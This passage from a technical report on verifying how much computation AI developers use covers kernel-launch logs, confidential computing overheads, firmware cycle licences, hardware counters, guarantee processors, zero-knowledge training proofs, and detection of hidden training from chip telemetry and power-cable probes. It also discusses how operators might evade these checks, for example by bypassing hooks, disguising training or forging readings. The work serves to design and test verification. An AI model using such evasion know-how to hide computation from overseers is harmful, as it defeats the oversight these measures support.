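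At the launch, AIwire (2024) described the product as keeping a tamperproof record of "every data object and code computed". This can only mean every object that passes through EQTY's software. A record of loaded code also doesn't show how many operations ran, because a program can load a GPU kernel once and run it a million times. No independent test of these claims appears to be public.

### What a valid signature leaves out

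A sound image and a protected key make the log hard to falsify, but it can still be incomplete because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, developers can run other software. The log can miss code that gets past the hook during an attested session, as well as any work the chip does when it isn't running attested software.

Certifying the whole image could prevent omissions from the log during the session. If the image contains only one route to the GPU and the hook is on that route, the log covers all GPU use. But developers need to bring their own GPU kernels, and compilers generate more while the program runs. An image that refused all unfamiliar code would block much ordinary work.

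A workable image would probably let developers add code but keep that code from reaching the hook. CUDA makes this difficult because launches go straight from the developer's process to the GPU. A separate, protected program would have to receive each launch, log it and pass it on. At the rates Tencent measured in training, the program would handle 170 to 1,700 launches per second on each GPU. That seems manageable, but nobody appears to have published a test. The log would contain a hash of each unfamiliar kernel, but someone would still have to work out how much arithmetic the kernel does.

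Admitting only approved code would solve that problem, since the verifier would have studied every kernel in advance. The image could check each kernel against a list of approved hashes, or the chip could do so with different firmware. Either way, a developer who tries hundreds of kernels in a week can't wait for a person to approve each one. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating the checks. Software inside the trusted environment could scan the code and usage data to infer what a workload is, or the developer could state why the workload complies and let the software check just that claim. A certificate signed with the session key would then show that the workload had passed, so the code could stay secret.

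None of these measures applies when the attested image isn't running. The owner can turn off confidential mode, and the change takes effect at the GPU's next reset. A verifier would therefore have to account for every chip-hour. Each chip has a unique certificate, so the verifier can keep an inventory and ask for an unbroken series of sessions from every chip on it. The GPU deletes its session keys when it resets, so a virtual machine can check that the GPU has stayed in the same session by testing whether its keys still work. Regular challenges with fresh random numbers would show that the virtual machine itself was still running.

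Some hours will always be missing because machines crash or need repair. The missing chip-seconds multiplied by peak speed give the most work that the operator could have hidden in them. For H100s running for a year, the share of chip-hours that could hold a run of 10^26 operations is:

| Number of H100s | Most operations in a year (BF16) | Share that could hide 10^26 operations in BF16 | Share in FP8 |
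|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 32% | 16% |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^27 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.1 × 10^28 | 0.32% | 0.16% |

The verifier can tolerate large gaps in a log covering 10,000 chips, but with 100,000 chips, ordinary repairs might use up the whole allowance for gaps. The timing of the gaps also matters, because a large training run needs thousands of chips at once for weeks. Scattered failures are much less suspicious than 5,000 neighbouring chips that stop reporting together for a month. To settle doubtful cases, the verifier could compare the log with physical measurements such as power consumption. Chips that were never in the inventory are a separate problem, because attestation from known chips will not reveal them.

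### What confidential computing costs on Blackwell

An operator would have to run in confidential mode all the time, so even a small slowdown would be expensive. Asad and Grunseid (2026) report the most detailed public measurements in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They used one machine with two Intel Xeon processors and eight B200s, and ran each workload with and without confidential computing on the same GPUs and disks. The inference figures below show lost throughput, and the training figures show extra time per step.

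| Workload | GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Inference, tuned software | 1 | Mostly under 1% |
| Inference, mixture-of-experts model, tuned | 4 | 1.5% |
| Inference, mixture-of-experts model, tuned | 8 | About 3% |
| Training, mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion parameters | 8 | 11% |
| Training, dense model, 41 billion parameters, 16-bit | 8 | 13% |
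| Training, dense model, 41 billion parameters, 8-bit | 8 | 24% |

Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in reporting low overhead, but they also report the configurations that performed badly. The low inference figures depend on long answers. With eight GPUs and 256-token answers, the overhead rose to about 14%.

Matrix multiplication hardly slows down. The extra time comes from communication, because confidential mode encrypts commands from the host and traffic between GPUs. A single launch took 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. Training slows down more than inference because its GPUs exchange more data. If the 11–13% overhead applied to the 10^26-operation run estimated earlier to cost $139 million, it would add $15–18 million.

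Tuned inference relies on replayed CUDA graphs. In a synthetic test with about 181 launches per step, confidential mode made a step of ordinary launches 2.41 times slower, but a step fully recorded as a graph only 1.04 times slower. A cuBLAS hook misses the replays, so a library log is badly incomplete in the setup that confidential mode slows least.

In confidential mode, NVIDIA also disables kernel tracing through CUPTI to stop protected data from leaking, so existing tracers that depend on it, such as Tencent's, would not work. The timing markers that a hook would normally place in the GPU's queue become unreliable for the same reason. The hook could still record matrix sizes, but it would have to get durations another way, such as from the GPU's internal clock.

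Support for using several GPUs together in confidential mode has improved quickly, but it is still limited to GPUs in the same machine. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne described an early-access version that worked on a single machine. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s but could use only one at a time in confidential mode. In June 2026, Asad and Grunseid used all eight B200s together, with encrypted links between them.

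A run on 10,000 GPUs involves 1,250 such machines. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but confidential mode blocks this on the system Asad and Grunseid tested. The data has to pass through the processors at both ends, along an encrypted path that carried about 10 GB per second for each GPU, compared with the 100 GB per second Petrie and Aarne give for a modern network card. The overhead of a large confidential training run can't be inferred from the 11–13% measured on one machine, and it could be much higher. A newer standard, TDISP, would let network cards join the protected area, but it wasn't available on that system.

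### Physical access and two research designs

Gu and colleagues report that researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments from both AMD and Intel, and that the fixes require prompt firmware and microcode updates. Their threat model for NVIDIA's system excludes sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the chip package to probe the connections inside. Petrie and Aarne likewise note that NVIDIA doesn't claim to protect against sophisticated physical tampering.

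This limit is reasonable for a cloud customer, because the provider has little to gain from taking a GPU apart. In usage attestation, though, the suspect may own the building that holds the chips and have years to tamper with them. Petrie and Aarne think such software may be good enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to attack it would be hard to hide. Between rival states, they see it as a stopgap, supported by tamper evidence, extra sensors and intelligence work, until better hardware is available.

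An older research design, *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018), would have given a verifier more information about GPU kernels than the NVIDIA report described earlier. The paper proposes changes to the GPU's command processor, which receives launches from the host. Trusted software on the host encrypts each launch, and a counter lets the GPU detect any that someone has dropped, repeated or reordered. The software can also request a hash of chosen parts of the program's GPU memory, including its kernels' code, which the NVIDIA report does not cover.

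Graviton assumes that the CPU and GPU packages and their firmware are sound. It protects a program from other code on the same GPU, but that code can still run, and the protected program's log would not include it. Volos and colleagues measured overheads of 17–33% on NVIDIA Titan cards, but they had to emulate Graviton's new hardware in software.

SAGE, a 2023 design for software-based attestation of GPU execution, needs no change to the GPU. According to Gu and colleagues, it uses Intel's SGX, an older trusted execution environment on the CPU, as a local verifier to establish trust in the GPU. Software-based attestation generally relies on timing. The verifier sends a random challenge, and the device runs carefully optimised code that calculates a checksum from the challenge and the contents of the device's memory. The device fails if the answer is wrong, or if it is late, since altered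 code should take longer to run.

The method therefore assumes that the verifier knows exactly which chip is responding and that nobody can write a faster version of the checksum. The second assumption looks weaker now that AI agents have several times written faster GPU kernels than experts had. SAGE also requires trust in SGX on the host, and a passed challenge shows only the GPU's state at that moment.

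### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a computation followed certain rules without revealing the data. The proof is mathematical, so the verifier wouldn't have to trust the maker of the chips. Existing methods are far too slow for large training runs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, a June 2026 preprint by Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, cites an earlier estimate that proving a training run would add an overhead of about 500,000 times. The fastest system it lists needs up to 15 minutes to prove one forward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, and a large run has millions of training steps. These systems also replace the GPU's floating-point numbers with a kind of exact arithmetic, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed.

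The preprint proposes a cheaper method that proves only a sample of the work:

1. Before training, the developer publishes hashes of the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights.
2. At every step, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in each layer, and the developer publishes those hashes too.
3. A device that the auditor controls hashes the traffic between machines.
4. The auditor picks steps at random. The developer reruns them from stored weights and proves that the results match the published hashes and the observed traffic.

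If a fraction f of the steps is false and challenging a false step always exposes it, q random challenges catch at least one false step with probability 1 − (1 − f)^q. When 1% of steps are false, 300 challenges have a 95% chance of catching at least one.

The preprint estimates an overhead of 2–10% for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, or $2–10 million on a $100 million run, excluding the cost of producing the proofs. Most of the overhead comes from making the GPUs produce bit-for-bit identical results when they repeat a calculation, which slowed a 7-billion-parameter model by 1.6–8.2% on eight H100s. When a developer splits each layer across several GPUs in a machine, current methods of making large transfers repeatable lose 64–89% of the bandwidth, and the preprint relies on a custom GPU kernel that nobody has written yet.

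Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months, and they list 13 open problems. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, so it would exclude much current frontier work. A realistic cost seems possible for ordinary dense pre-training, but this is an estimate because the system hasn't been built yet.

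The proposal gives better evidence of completeness than a signed log can, because the network device gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't write. The auditor should be able to notice traffic that the declared run can't reproduce. But the device covers only the links where the auditor has installed it, and it can't observe traffic between GPUs inside a machine.

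## Could the hook sit lower, in the driver, the firmware or the chip?

A library hook misses any work that reaches the chip by another route. Because all routes end at the same tensor cores, a hook closer to the silicon ought to miss less, but only if launches pass through the layer that holds it. On NVIDIA's chips, ordinary launches bypass both the operating-system driver and the main firmware.

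### The operating-system driver

NVIDIA's user-space driver submits work directly to the GPU, because switching into privileged code for every launch would waste time. Yan, Karlin and Grant (2026), in *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight*, describe the path:

1. When a program starts, the operating-system driver gives it access to a queue and to the "doorbell", a register on the GPU that signals new work.
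2. To launch something, the user-space driver writes commands into a buffer and adds the buffer's address and length to the queue.
3. It then writes the queue's number to the doorbell.
4. A hardware unit on the GPU fetches the commands and passes them to the engines that calculate or copy data.

The operating-system driver takes part only in the first step. It can record which programs have queues and how much device memory they hold, but not how many GPU kernels they launch.

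Yan and colleagues got around this by modifying the driver. Their version pauses the program whenever it writes to the doorbell, reads the new commands, and only then forwards the signal to the GPU. Every program must get doorbell access from this driver, so the method should also catch runtimes that bypass CUDA, such as tinygrad's. It would not catch work sent through a replacement driver, such as Nouveau.

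Capturing the commands is easier than interpreting them. Yan and colleagues could decode a memory copy completely, including its source, destination and length. But many of the commands that start a CUDA graph use internal NVIDIA terms with no public explanation, so for graphs they measured only the volume of commands and the number of doorbell writes. They compared two versions of CUDA, using chains of up to 2,000 small GPU kernels:

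| One launch of a recorded graph | CUDA 11.8 | CUDA 13.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Commands for 1 kernel | 328 bytes | 340 bytes |
| Commands for 2,000 kernels | 45,476 bytes | 2,216 bytes |
| Host time for 2,000 kernels | 209 microseconds | 5.9 microseconds |
| Doorbell writes for 2,000 kernels | Many | 1 |

With CUDA 13.0, launching a graph takes about one byte of commands per kernel, which is too little to hold each kernel's address and arguments. The program must have sent those to the device earlier, when it uploaded the graph. A driver hook would therefore have to capture the upload, work out what it contained, and match it to each later launch. Because launches changed between versions, the hook's developers would also have to update it as NVIDIA revises CUDA.

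The slowdown is unknown, because Yan and colleagues ran their timings on the unmodified driver. If each pause took 20 microseconds, the 1,700 launches per second at the top of Tencent's range would occupy about 3% of one processor core per GPU. The 14,000 launches per second estimated earlier for text generation would occupy 28%, though replaying graphs would reduce this.

NVIDIA publishes this driver's source code, so a university team could add a hook to it, but an operator could also remove one. The hook's records would therefore be trustworthy only inside an attested image that the operator can't alter. This is still probably the quickest of the lower hooks to deploy, since a prototype already works on an A40, a data-centre GPU from 2020. Yan and colleagues say later generations use the same submission method.

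### The firmware

One reason to put a log in firmware is that the chip runs only firmware NVIDIA has signed. But the firmware on the GPU System Processor (GSP) has a different job. According to *GSP Firmware*, a chapter of NVIDIA's driver documentation, it initialises and manages the GPU, which the driver used to do on the host. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* quotes NVIDIA's explanation that the software for this is now split between the host and the GSP. According to Gu and colleagues, the GSP communicates only with the operating-system driver.

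Since an ordinary launch never enters the operating-system driver, it shouldn't reach the GSP either. The GSP would handle a program's request for a queue or memory, and hardware would then run whatever arrived in the queue. This is an inference from public documents, because NVIDIA keeps the firmware's source code private.

Another processor, SEC2, is closer to the workload. Gu and colleagues found that the user-space driver can communicate with it directly. They say it sets up the protected part of the GPU's memory, attests to the device and secures data on its way to the GPU. None of these tasks requires a record of which GPU kernels ran.

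Firmware could still gather evidence by inspecting the chip from time to time, as Shavit's memory snapshots would, but occasional samples don't give an exact FLOP total.

Putting the hook in signed firmware would stop the operator from rewriting it, but the verifier couldn't read the firmware. Petrie and Aarne expect auditors to find firmware on a proprietary chip harder to check than a processor built for the purpose. NVIDIA would also have to write and sign any change to the firmware.

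### A licence measured in clock cycles

The most detailed firmware proposal avoids the launch path altogether. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, designed a licence that lets a chip run for a set number of clock cycles:

1. A regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity, a licence number and a number of cycles.
2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the licence is for this chip, and accepts only a licence number higher than any it has used before.
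3. It records the number in memory that the operator can't easily change, and adds the cycles to its allowance.
4. The allowance falls as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they correspond closely to time in use. The firmware doesn't have to detect particular kinds of workload, so he expected the firmware change to be simpler than NVIDIA's earlier restriction on cryptocurrency mining.

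The scheme is meant for enforcement, but it would also produce a crude record of usage. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles. An H100 running at 1.83 billion cycles per second would use that up in 6.3 days and could perform at most 5.4 × 10^20 BF16 operations in that time. A run of 10^26 operations would need at least 185,000 such licences, or about 19 for each chip in a cluster of 10,000. The regulator could calculate this upper limit on operations from its own list of licences, whatever software the operator used.

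The true total could be far below the ceiling, because cycles pass while a chip waits for data, and in this design a chip that loses power loses the rest of its licence. The list doesn't show how many models the chips trained, and it leaves out chips that never received the new firmware.

The design needs three security features: firmware signature checks, a block on returning to older versions, and secure permanent memory. NVIDIA's public documents suggest that the H100 has all three, but its secure memory may have only tens or hundreds of spare bits. If each licence used up one bit and a chip had 100 to spare, each licence would have to last about 18 days for the chip to work for five years. Longer licences would give the regulator less control, because an operator could keep using the chip for longer after the regulator stopped issuing them.

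Petrie acknowledges that the firmware version would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but he thinks these might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. A flaw in any signed release is a more general danger, because a chip could keep using that release until its owner installed a newer version and blocked the old one.

### Hardware counters

A counter attached to the tensor cores would register arithmetic from any source, including a megakernel or an independent runtime. The H100 already has such counters, so the measurement itself requires no new hardware.

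Counter readings are hard to protect. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* warns that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters, and that the H100 has no sealed log to store their values in. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates existing counters as the cheapest way to meter on-chip but the weakest against an adversary, because NVIDIA built them for debugging and software can reach them through firmware interfaces.

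The firmware could perhaps make up for this by reading the counters itself, keeping a running total that the host can't reset, and signing the total with the chip's attestation key. Each chip would then report a single number, which is far less data than a log of library calls. It isn't public whether NVIDIA could block the host's access to the counters on existing chips.

Even an accurate counter won't match a library log exactly. A GPU kernel may process a matrix in tiles of 128 rows and pad any incomplete tile with zeros. For a matrix of 130 rows, it would process 256, and the counter would register almost twice as many operations as the matrix sizes imply. The verifier would have to know how much padding is normal before treating the difference as hidden work.

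### A separate guarantee processor

The flexHEG proposals put the monitoring on a separate small computer, the guarantee processor, inside a secure enclosure with the accelerator. Because the processor does little else, it can be simple enough for outsiders to audit, and its whole design could be published. Petrie and Aarne suggest that rival parties could each supply a processor, with three running the same instructions and a majority vote settling any disagreement. Changing the monitoring rules would require signatures from an agreed number of the parties, so neither the operator nor NVIDIA could change them alone.

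The guarantee processor could recover some of the meaning that a counter loses. The developer's software would declare each operation as it ran, such as multiplying two particular blocks of memory, and the processor would recompute a random part of the result. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to have 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, but simple checks need much less. Checking one entry in the product of two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes about 16,000 operations, while the whole multiplication takes 1.1 trillion. If the chip had done something else, almost every entry would be wrong, so a single check would probably reveal it.

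These checks are difficult to time because the guarantee processor has to read the inputs before the program overwrites them, but making the program wait would slow it down. The processor also has to allow for small rounding differences. Correct declarations don't prove that the chip did nothing else, so the verifier would still need an independent total to compare them with.

Petrie and Aarne consider several places for this processor. One of the processors already on the GPU would have the best access, but using it requires NVIDIA's help. A server's management module is easy to replace, but it isn't on the main data path, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings. They favour the network card, which carries data between machines and can read the GPU's memory. Cloud companies already replace these cards. Amazon, for instance, uses its own in NVIDIA's NVL72 systems, which connect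 72 GPUs in one rack.

The network card also has less data to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the computing power needed to encrypt each kind of traffic, as a share of an H100's own:

| Traffic | Data per second | Share of an H100's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Between the GPU and its memory | 3,000 GB | 11% |
| Between GPUs over NVLink | 900 GB | 3% |
| Towards the wider network | 128 GB | 0.5% |

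A monitor in the network card wouldn't observe traffic between GPUs in the same rack, but this matters little for a threshold of 10^26 operations. A rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, each doing about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second in BF16, would take almost 18 years to perform that many operations. Any run that reached the threshold in a reasonable time would have to send data between racks, and so through the network cards.

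A network card can't count FLOPs directly, though. The FLOP-counting scheme described earlier assumes the Interlock already has a count for its own accelerator, based on hardware counters, the code that ran or power use. If the verifier trusts none of these, the Interlock could multiply the accelerator's peak speed by the time since it started. The scheme would then give an upper limit on the FLOPs used by all the chips behind a finished model. Unlike billing records or licences, it would also show which chips had exchanged data.

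This design conflicts with confidential mode, which on current machines stops network cards from reading the GPU's memory. Petrie and Aarne suggest that NVIDIA may have to change this anyway to make confidential mode efficient across many machines. Large cloud companies also have their own systems for network management and encryption, which would be expensive to replace.

The meter could be built into the silicon of future chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design by Petrie with thousands of small security blocks, each of which disables part of the chip when its allowance runs out. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. According to the paper, 40,000 per block would probably be too few once designers add protection against physical attacks.

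### More coverage, less meaning

A single multiplication shows what each layer could contribute. Suppose a program that is already running multiplies two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices:

| Place of the hook | What it could record |
|---|---|
| cuBLAS | The three sizes, the number format and the memory addresses |
| CUDA runtime | The GPU kernel, the number of threads and the arguments |
| Operating-system driver, as supplied | Nothing new |
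| Operating-system driver, modified to watch the doorbell | The commands that start the kernel |
| GSP firmware | Probably nothing new |
| Tensor-core counter | 1.1 × 10^12 operations, or slightly more with padding |
| Network card | Nothing until data leaves the machine |

A lower hook doesn't automatically cover more. A verifier would learn less about this multiplication from the operating-system driver, as NVIDIA supplies it, or from the GSP firmware than from a library hook. Watching the doorbell or counting at the tensor cores does increase coverage, but the doorbell commands don't contain the matrix sizes in any documented form, and the counter measures only the amount of arithmetic.

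For 10,000 H100s working all year, counters might show a total of 10^26 operations. That would be consistent with one model at the threshold, ten models at a tenth of it, or a year of answering customers' questions. A total below 10^26 could prove that no run had passed the threshold, but with a higher total the verifier would need to know which chips had worked together and on what. A library log has some of this information, so the counters and the log are more useful together.

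### A chip that runs only approved code

A stricter design, like the signed-code variant that Shavit considered, would make the chip refuse any GPU kernel without an approved signature. This would close most of the gaps in the library hook. The approving body could supply a formula for calculating each kernel's FLOPs from its arguments, and an independent runtime would have to use approved kernels too.

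The chip would still have to log each launch and have a reliable place to check signatures. GPU kernels reach the device as data in its memory, and on NVIDIA's chips the GSP firmware doesn't appear to handle ordinary launches. So the chip would have to control which parts of its memory can hold executable code, and let only approved code into them. No public document shows that a firmware update alone would let existing chips do this.

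Approval would not reveal what the code is for. Training uses more matrix multiplications than inference, but of the same kind. The weight update that follows can be as simple as multiplying one matrix by a small number and subtracting the result from another. A chip that allows these operations for inference therefore also allows most of what training needs.

Some GPU kernels can also do almost anything. A megakernel may work through a list of tasks stored in memory, so checking its code reveals little about what it will do unless someone also checks the list. Petrie and Aarne mention Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a given kind of behaviour. They are unsure how much this matters for accelerator workloads, which are simpler than programs in general. Checking a record of what ran avoids the problem, because the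 verifier doesn't have to predict the program's behaviour.

### A fixed set of calls

The device could accept only calls from a fixed API instead of approving separate kernels. Petrie and Aarne describe a restricted framework of this kind and note that there are fairly few basic operations. Google's TPUs, for example, mainly support operations on tensors (arrays of numbers), ordinary arithmetic and a few functions such as exponentials.

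How well this prevents a forbidden use depends on how general the calls are. If they include matrix multiplication, developers can build training out of them. If the only call is "run this approved model on this text", with the weights locked, developers can't train anything, but they also can't do research on new models. Petrie and Aarne suggest a middle option, in which developers must declare the whole computation in advance and can't use loops that depend on the data. Under this rule, a dense model could answer a prompt by running a fixed number of steps, but a mixture-of-experts model, a design many frontier models now use, couldn't because it chooses each token's experts as it runs.

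A fixed API would suit a company that serves finished models much better than a lab that trains them. But the company would still need a new approval whenever it changed its attention method or number format.

### What approval would cost researchers

NVIDIA's agent for writing attention kernels explored more than 500 ideas in a week. Waiting an hour for approval before running each one would have added about three weeks, and waiting a minute would have added about eight hours. Compilers that test several versions of a kernel would multiply the number of approval requests.

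One way to automate approval is to approve the compiler, run it in a protected environment, and let it sign whatever it produces. The compiler could insert code into each GPU kernel to count operations, and researchers could try new kernels without seeking approval for each one. But this would exclude kernels written in NVIDIA's low-level instruction language, which specialists use when a compiler's output is too slow. Developers could still use an approved copy of cuBLAS for ordinary matrix multiplications, so the exclusion would mainly affect new operations that no library offers yet.

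A regulator could also exempt a small number of chips. A hundred H100s running all year can perform at most 3.1 × 10^24 operations in BF16, or about 3% of the threshold. Researchers could develop kernels on those chips and submit only the finished versions for approval. This would work for most matrix and attention kernels, which people can test on a few GPUs, but less well for code that exchanges data across thousands of chips. The verifier would also have to make sure that the number of exempt chips didn't grow.

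Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that developers would accept cost increases of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% to satisfy a regulation, and 20% with high-level political support. An approved compiler might stay within the 5% limit for a large training run, where a few kernels run most of the computation for months. It would probably exceed that limit for a team whose work is writing new kernels.

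### How soon each could be ready

Published estimates range from months to most of a decade:

| Approach | Estimate | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Hook in the operating-system driver | Research prototype exists | An attested image that the operator can't alter |
| Firmware licence | 3 months for a proof of concept, 6 for a sturdier version, 12 to deployment | The chip maker writing and signing it |
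| Retrofitted guarantee processor | 2–4 years | Easy integration with current machines |
| Hardened security module | 18 months to 4 years of development | Work by leading chip firms |
| Integrated hardware displacing older chips | 3.7–7.9 years | Continued fast growth in computing power |

Petrie's 2024 firmware estimates describe the best case. He expected a hardware version of the licence to take two to four years. CNAS likewise proposed starting with firmware on exported chips, then making the chips tamper-evident and hardening later generations so that verifiers would need fewer inspections.

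Petrie and Aarne outline a $10–100 million project for the retrofitted processor. Designing an open-source guarantee processor would take 10–40 person-years, and a system for declaring and checking operations would take about 20 more. They consider integration with current machines the main uncertainty. If integration proves difficult, the monitoring would have to wait until chip designers build it into new products.

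The longest estimate, by Petrie and Aarne, is one to four years to add the hardware to all leading chip designs, plus 2.7–3.9 years for the new chips to make the previous generation useless for frontier work. The second range assumes that the installed stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent rate. If growth slows, older chips without monitoring stay useful for longer.

In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 governance mechanisms on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It put on-chip FLOP metering, flexHEG's verifiable claims and hardware-enforced licensing in the third category, "requires R&D", meaning they are plausible but have no working prototype. It also reports an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to deploy widely.

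That rating is hard to reconcile with Petrie's estimate of 12 months for a firmware licence. The two assessments differ mainly in the opponent they assume. Petrie assumed help from the chip maker and accepted that someone with the right equipment might defeat the licence on some chips. The 2026 paper assessed whether a mechanism could withstand a state that owns the chips. It rated attestation built on existing commercial security features as "near-term". For the next few years, it suggests using existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate, and reserving enclosed guarantee processors for international agreements.

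Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres companies planned to build in the second half of the decade. Their estimate implies that if a chip maker began work on integrated hardware in late 2026, chips with that hardware would displace older ones between mid-2030 and late 2034.

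## Can measurements outside the software show that a log is incomplete?

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 H100s for a day and logs 3.4 × 10^22 operations. At their peak BF16 speed of 989 × 10^12 operations per second each, the chips could have performed 8.5 × 10^22, so the log accounts for 40% of the maximum. The log alone doesn't show whether the other 60% is all ordinary inefficiency or includes work that never passed through the hook.

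### How large an honest gap can be

Published figures for how close chips get to their peak speed vary widely. The Ascend training run described earlier reached 11.67% of peak before tuning and 34.22% afterwards. The Megatron-LM team reported 52% for a trillion-parameter model on 3,072 A100s. A multiplication running alone on a chip can go faster. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured up to 246.9 × 10^12 16-bit operations per second on an A100, 79% of that chip's peak.

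A log at 40% therefore looks normal for a large run. It would look just as normal if the chips had really worked at 52% and the log had left out almost a quarter of what they did. How much hidden work the verifier can't exclude depends on how fast they think the chips could have gone:

| Highest speed the verifier thinks possible | Unexplained operations per day, 1,000 H100s | Time for 100,000 H100s to hide 10^26 operations |
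|---|---|---|
| 52% of peak | 1.0 × 10^22 | 98 days |
| 79% of peak | 3.3 × 10^22 | 30 days |
| 100% of peak | 5.1 × 10^22 | 20 days |

If the log includes durations, the verifier can account for time as well as arithmetic. Suppose the logged multiplications ran at 70% of peak. They would fill 57% of the day, or 13.7 hours on each chip. In the training profile by Agarwal and colleagues, the vendor libraries took 64% of the GPU's working time. If the same share applied here, the whole job would take 21.3 hours, leaving 2.7 hours per chip unexplained. But that profile came from a single chip, so it doesn't include communication between machines, which could easily take up the remaining time.

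A trustworthy count of tensor core activity would show directly whether a log is incomplete, but operators can alter today's counters. Researchers have therefore looked for other evidence of what a chip is doing.

### Readings from the chip's own sensors

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used readings that recent NVIDIA GPUs already provide through NVML, NVIDIA's management library. Once a second, they recorded nine signals, none of which reveals weights, data or code: how busy the chip and its memory were, the amount of memory in use, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic to and from the host. They collected 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200.

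The classifier is a random forest, in which 400 decision trees vote on each 30-second stretch of data. It separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy, but wrongly flagged 3.06% of the stretches that contained no training. At that rate, about 31 of every 1,000 chips that only run inference would be flagged at any moment, so a verifier would have to look for chips that stay flagged over many readings.

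The harder tests used disguised training. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised disguises, retrained the classifier on them, and devised new ones, producing 20 families of disguises in all. They then tested the classifier on each family after training it on all the others. Accuracy averaged 95.2% on disguises designed without access to the classifier. On the hardest ones, which they designed with access to its inner workings, detection ranged from 43% to 87%. After the classifier was trained on examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time.

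Disguises that spread the work over several GPUs were the easiest to detect, with at least 99.6% caught. This is encouraging, because any run near a compute threshold needs thousands of GPUs. Rahman and Tajdari attribute the high detection rate to the traffic that training sends over NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between GPUs. None of their nine signals measures that traffic directly, so the classifier must be detecting its side effects.

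All these results assume that nobody can tamper with the readings, that the chip signs the readings sent to the verifier, and that the monitoring software is the approved version. A cloud company that monitors its customers can come close to meeting these conditions because it controls the host. An operator who owns the machines could send fabricated readings. Preventing this would require much the same secure hardware as protecting a library log, so the readings would hardly be an independent check on that operator's log.

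Rahman and Tajdari expect energy to become the most durable clue. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as reading it in inference, and the extra computation uses energy however the software is written. But one token of training can use the same energy as three of inference, so a verifier who measures energy also needs a trustworthy token count from another source.

More detailed counters are available, but using them slows a job much more. WAVE, a system that Xu and colleagues published in 2026, reads 24 performance counters for each GPU kernel. According to Rahman and Tajdari, it identifies families of inference models with 87–93% accuracy but adds 1,200–5,300% to the running time. A one-hour job would take between 13 and 54 hours. That rules out continuous monitoring, though a verifier might still use such a tool for a spot check lasting a few seconds. The accuracy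 figures aren't comparable with those for NVML, because WAVE distinguishes kinds of inference from one another.

### A probe on the power cable

The verifier can measure the chip's electricity supply instead of trusting the chip's own readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clipped a Rogowski probe, a coil that senses changes in current, around the power cable of one H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces of 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads, at 10 million samples per second.

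The classifier distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy on language models it had not been trained on. It recognized training mainly by the weight update, when the chip waits for memory and so draws less current than during the multiplications before and after. Most of the useful signal was below 20 kHz, and keeping only one sample in 256 made little difference, so a practical probe could be far slower and cheaper than the experimental one.

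Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training under four kinds of disguise. A classifier that had seen the other three kinds caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. Under the fourth it caught 48–88%, depending on the language model, and an extra rule that looks for the weight update raised this to at least 98%. The disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so even a successful one would be expensive in a large run. (Their paper quotes 98.2% as the average accuracy of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier on unseen disguises. The original gives 92.2% when the hardest ones are included.)

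A classifier of this kind learns to recognize training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) takes the opposite approach, which suits a usage log better. The operator declares what the chip will run, and the verifier records the supply current while the chip runs the declared work. A model is fitted only to those recordings, so it needs no examples of forbidden work, and it flags anything that looks different.

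Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours. The declared work was idling, reading prompts and generating text with a small language model of 168 million parameters. The check flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, even when the training was disguised in one of five ways. As a continuous monitor, it raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

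That false-alarm rate is very uncertain. The chip was generating text for less than half an hour of the 8.8 hours and was idle for the rest. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours, 1,000 GPUs would produce more than 100 an hour, far too many for inspectors to follow up in person.

The recordings have two uses: they show the model what declared work looks like, and they set the threshold for an alarm. Kimpson tested what happens when they are incomplete:

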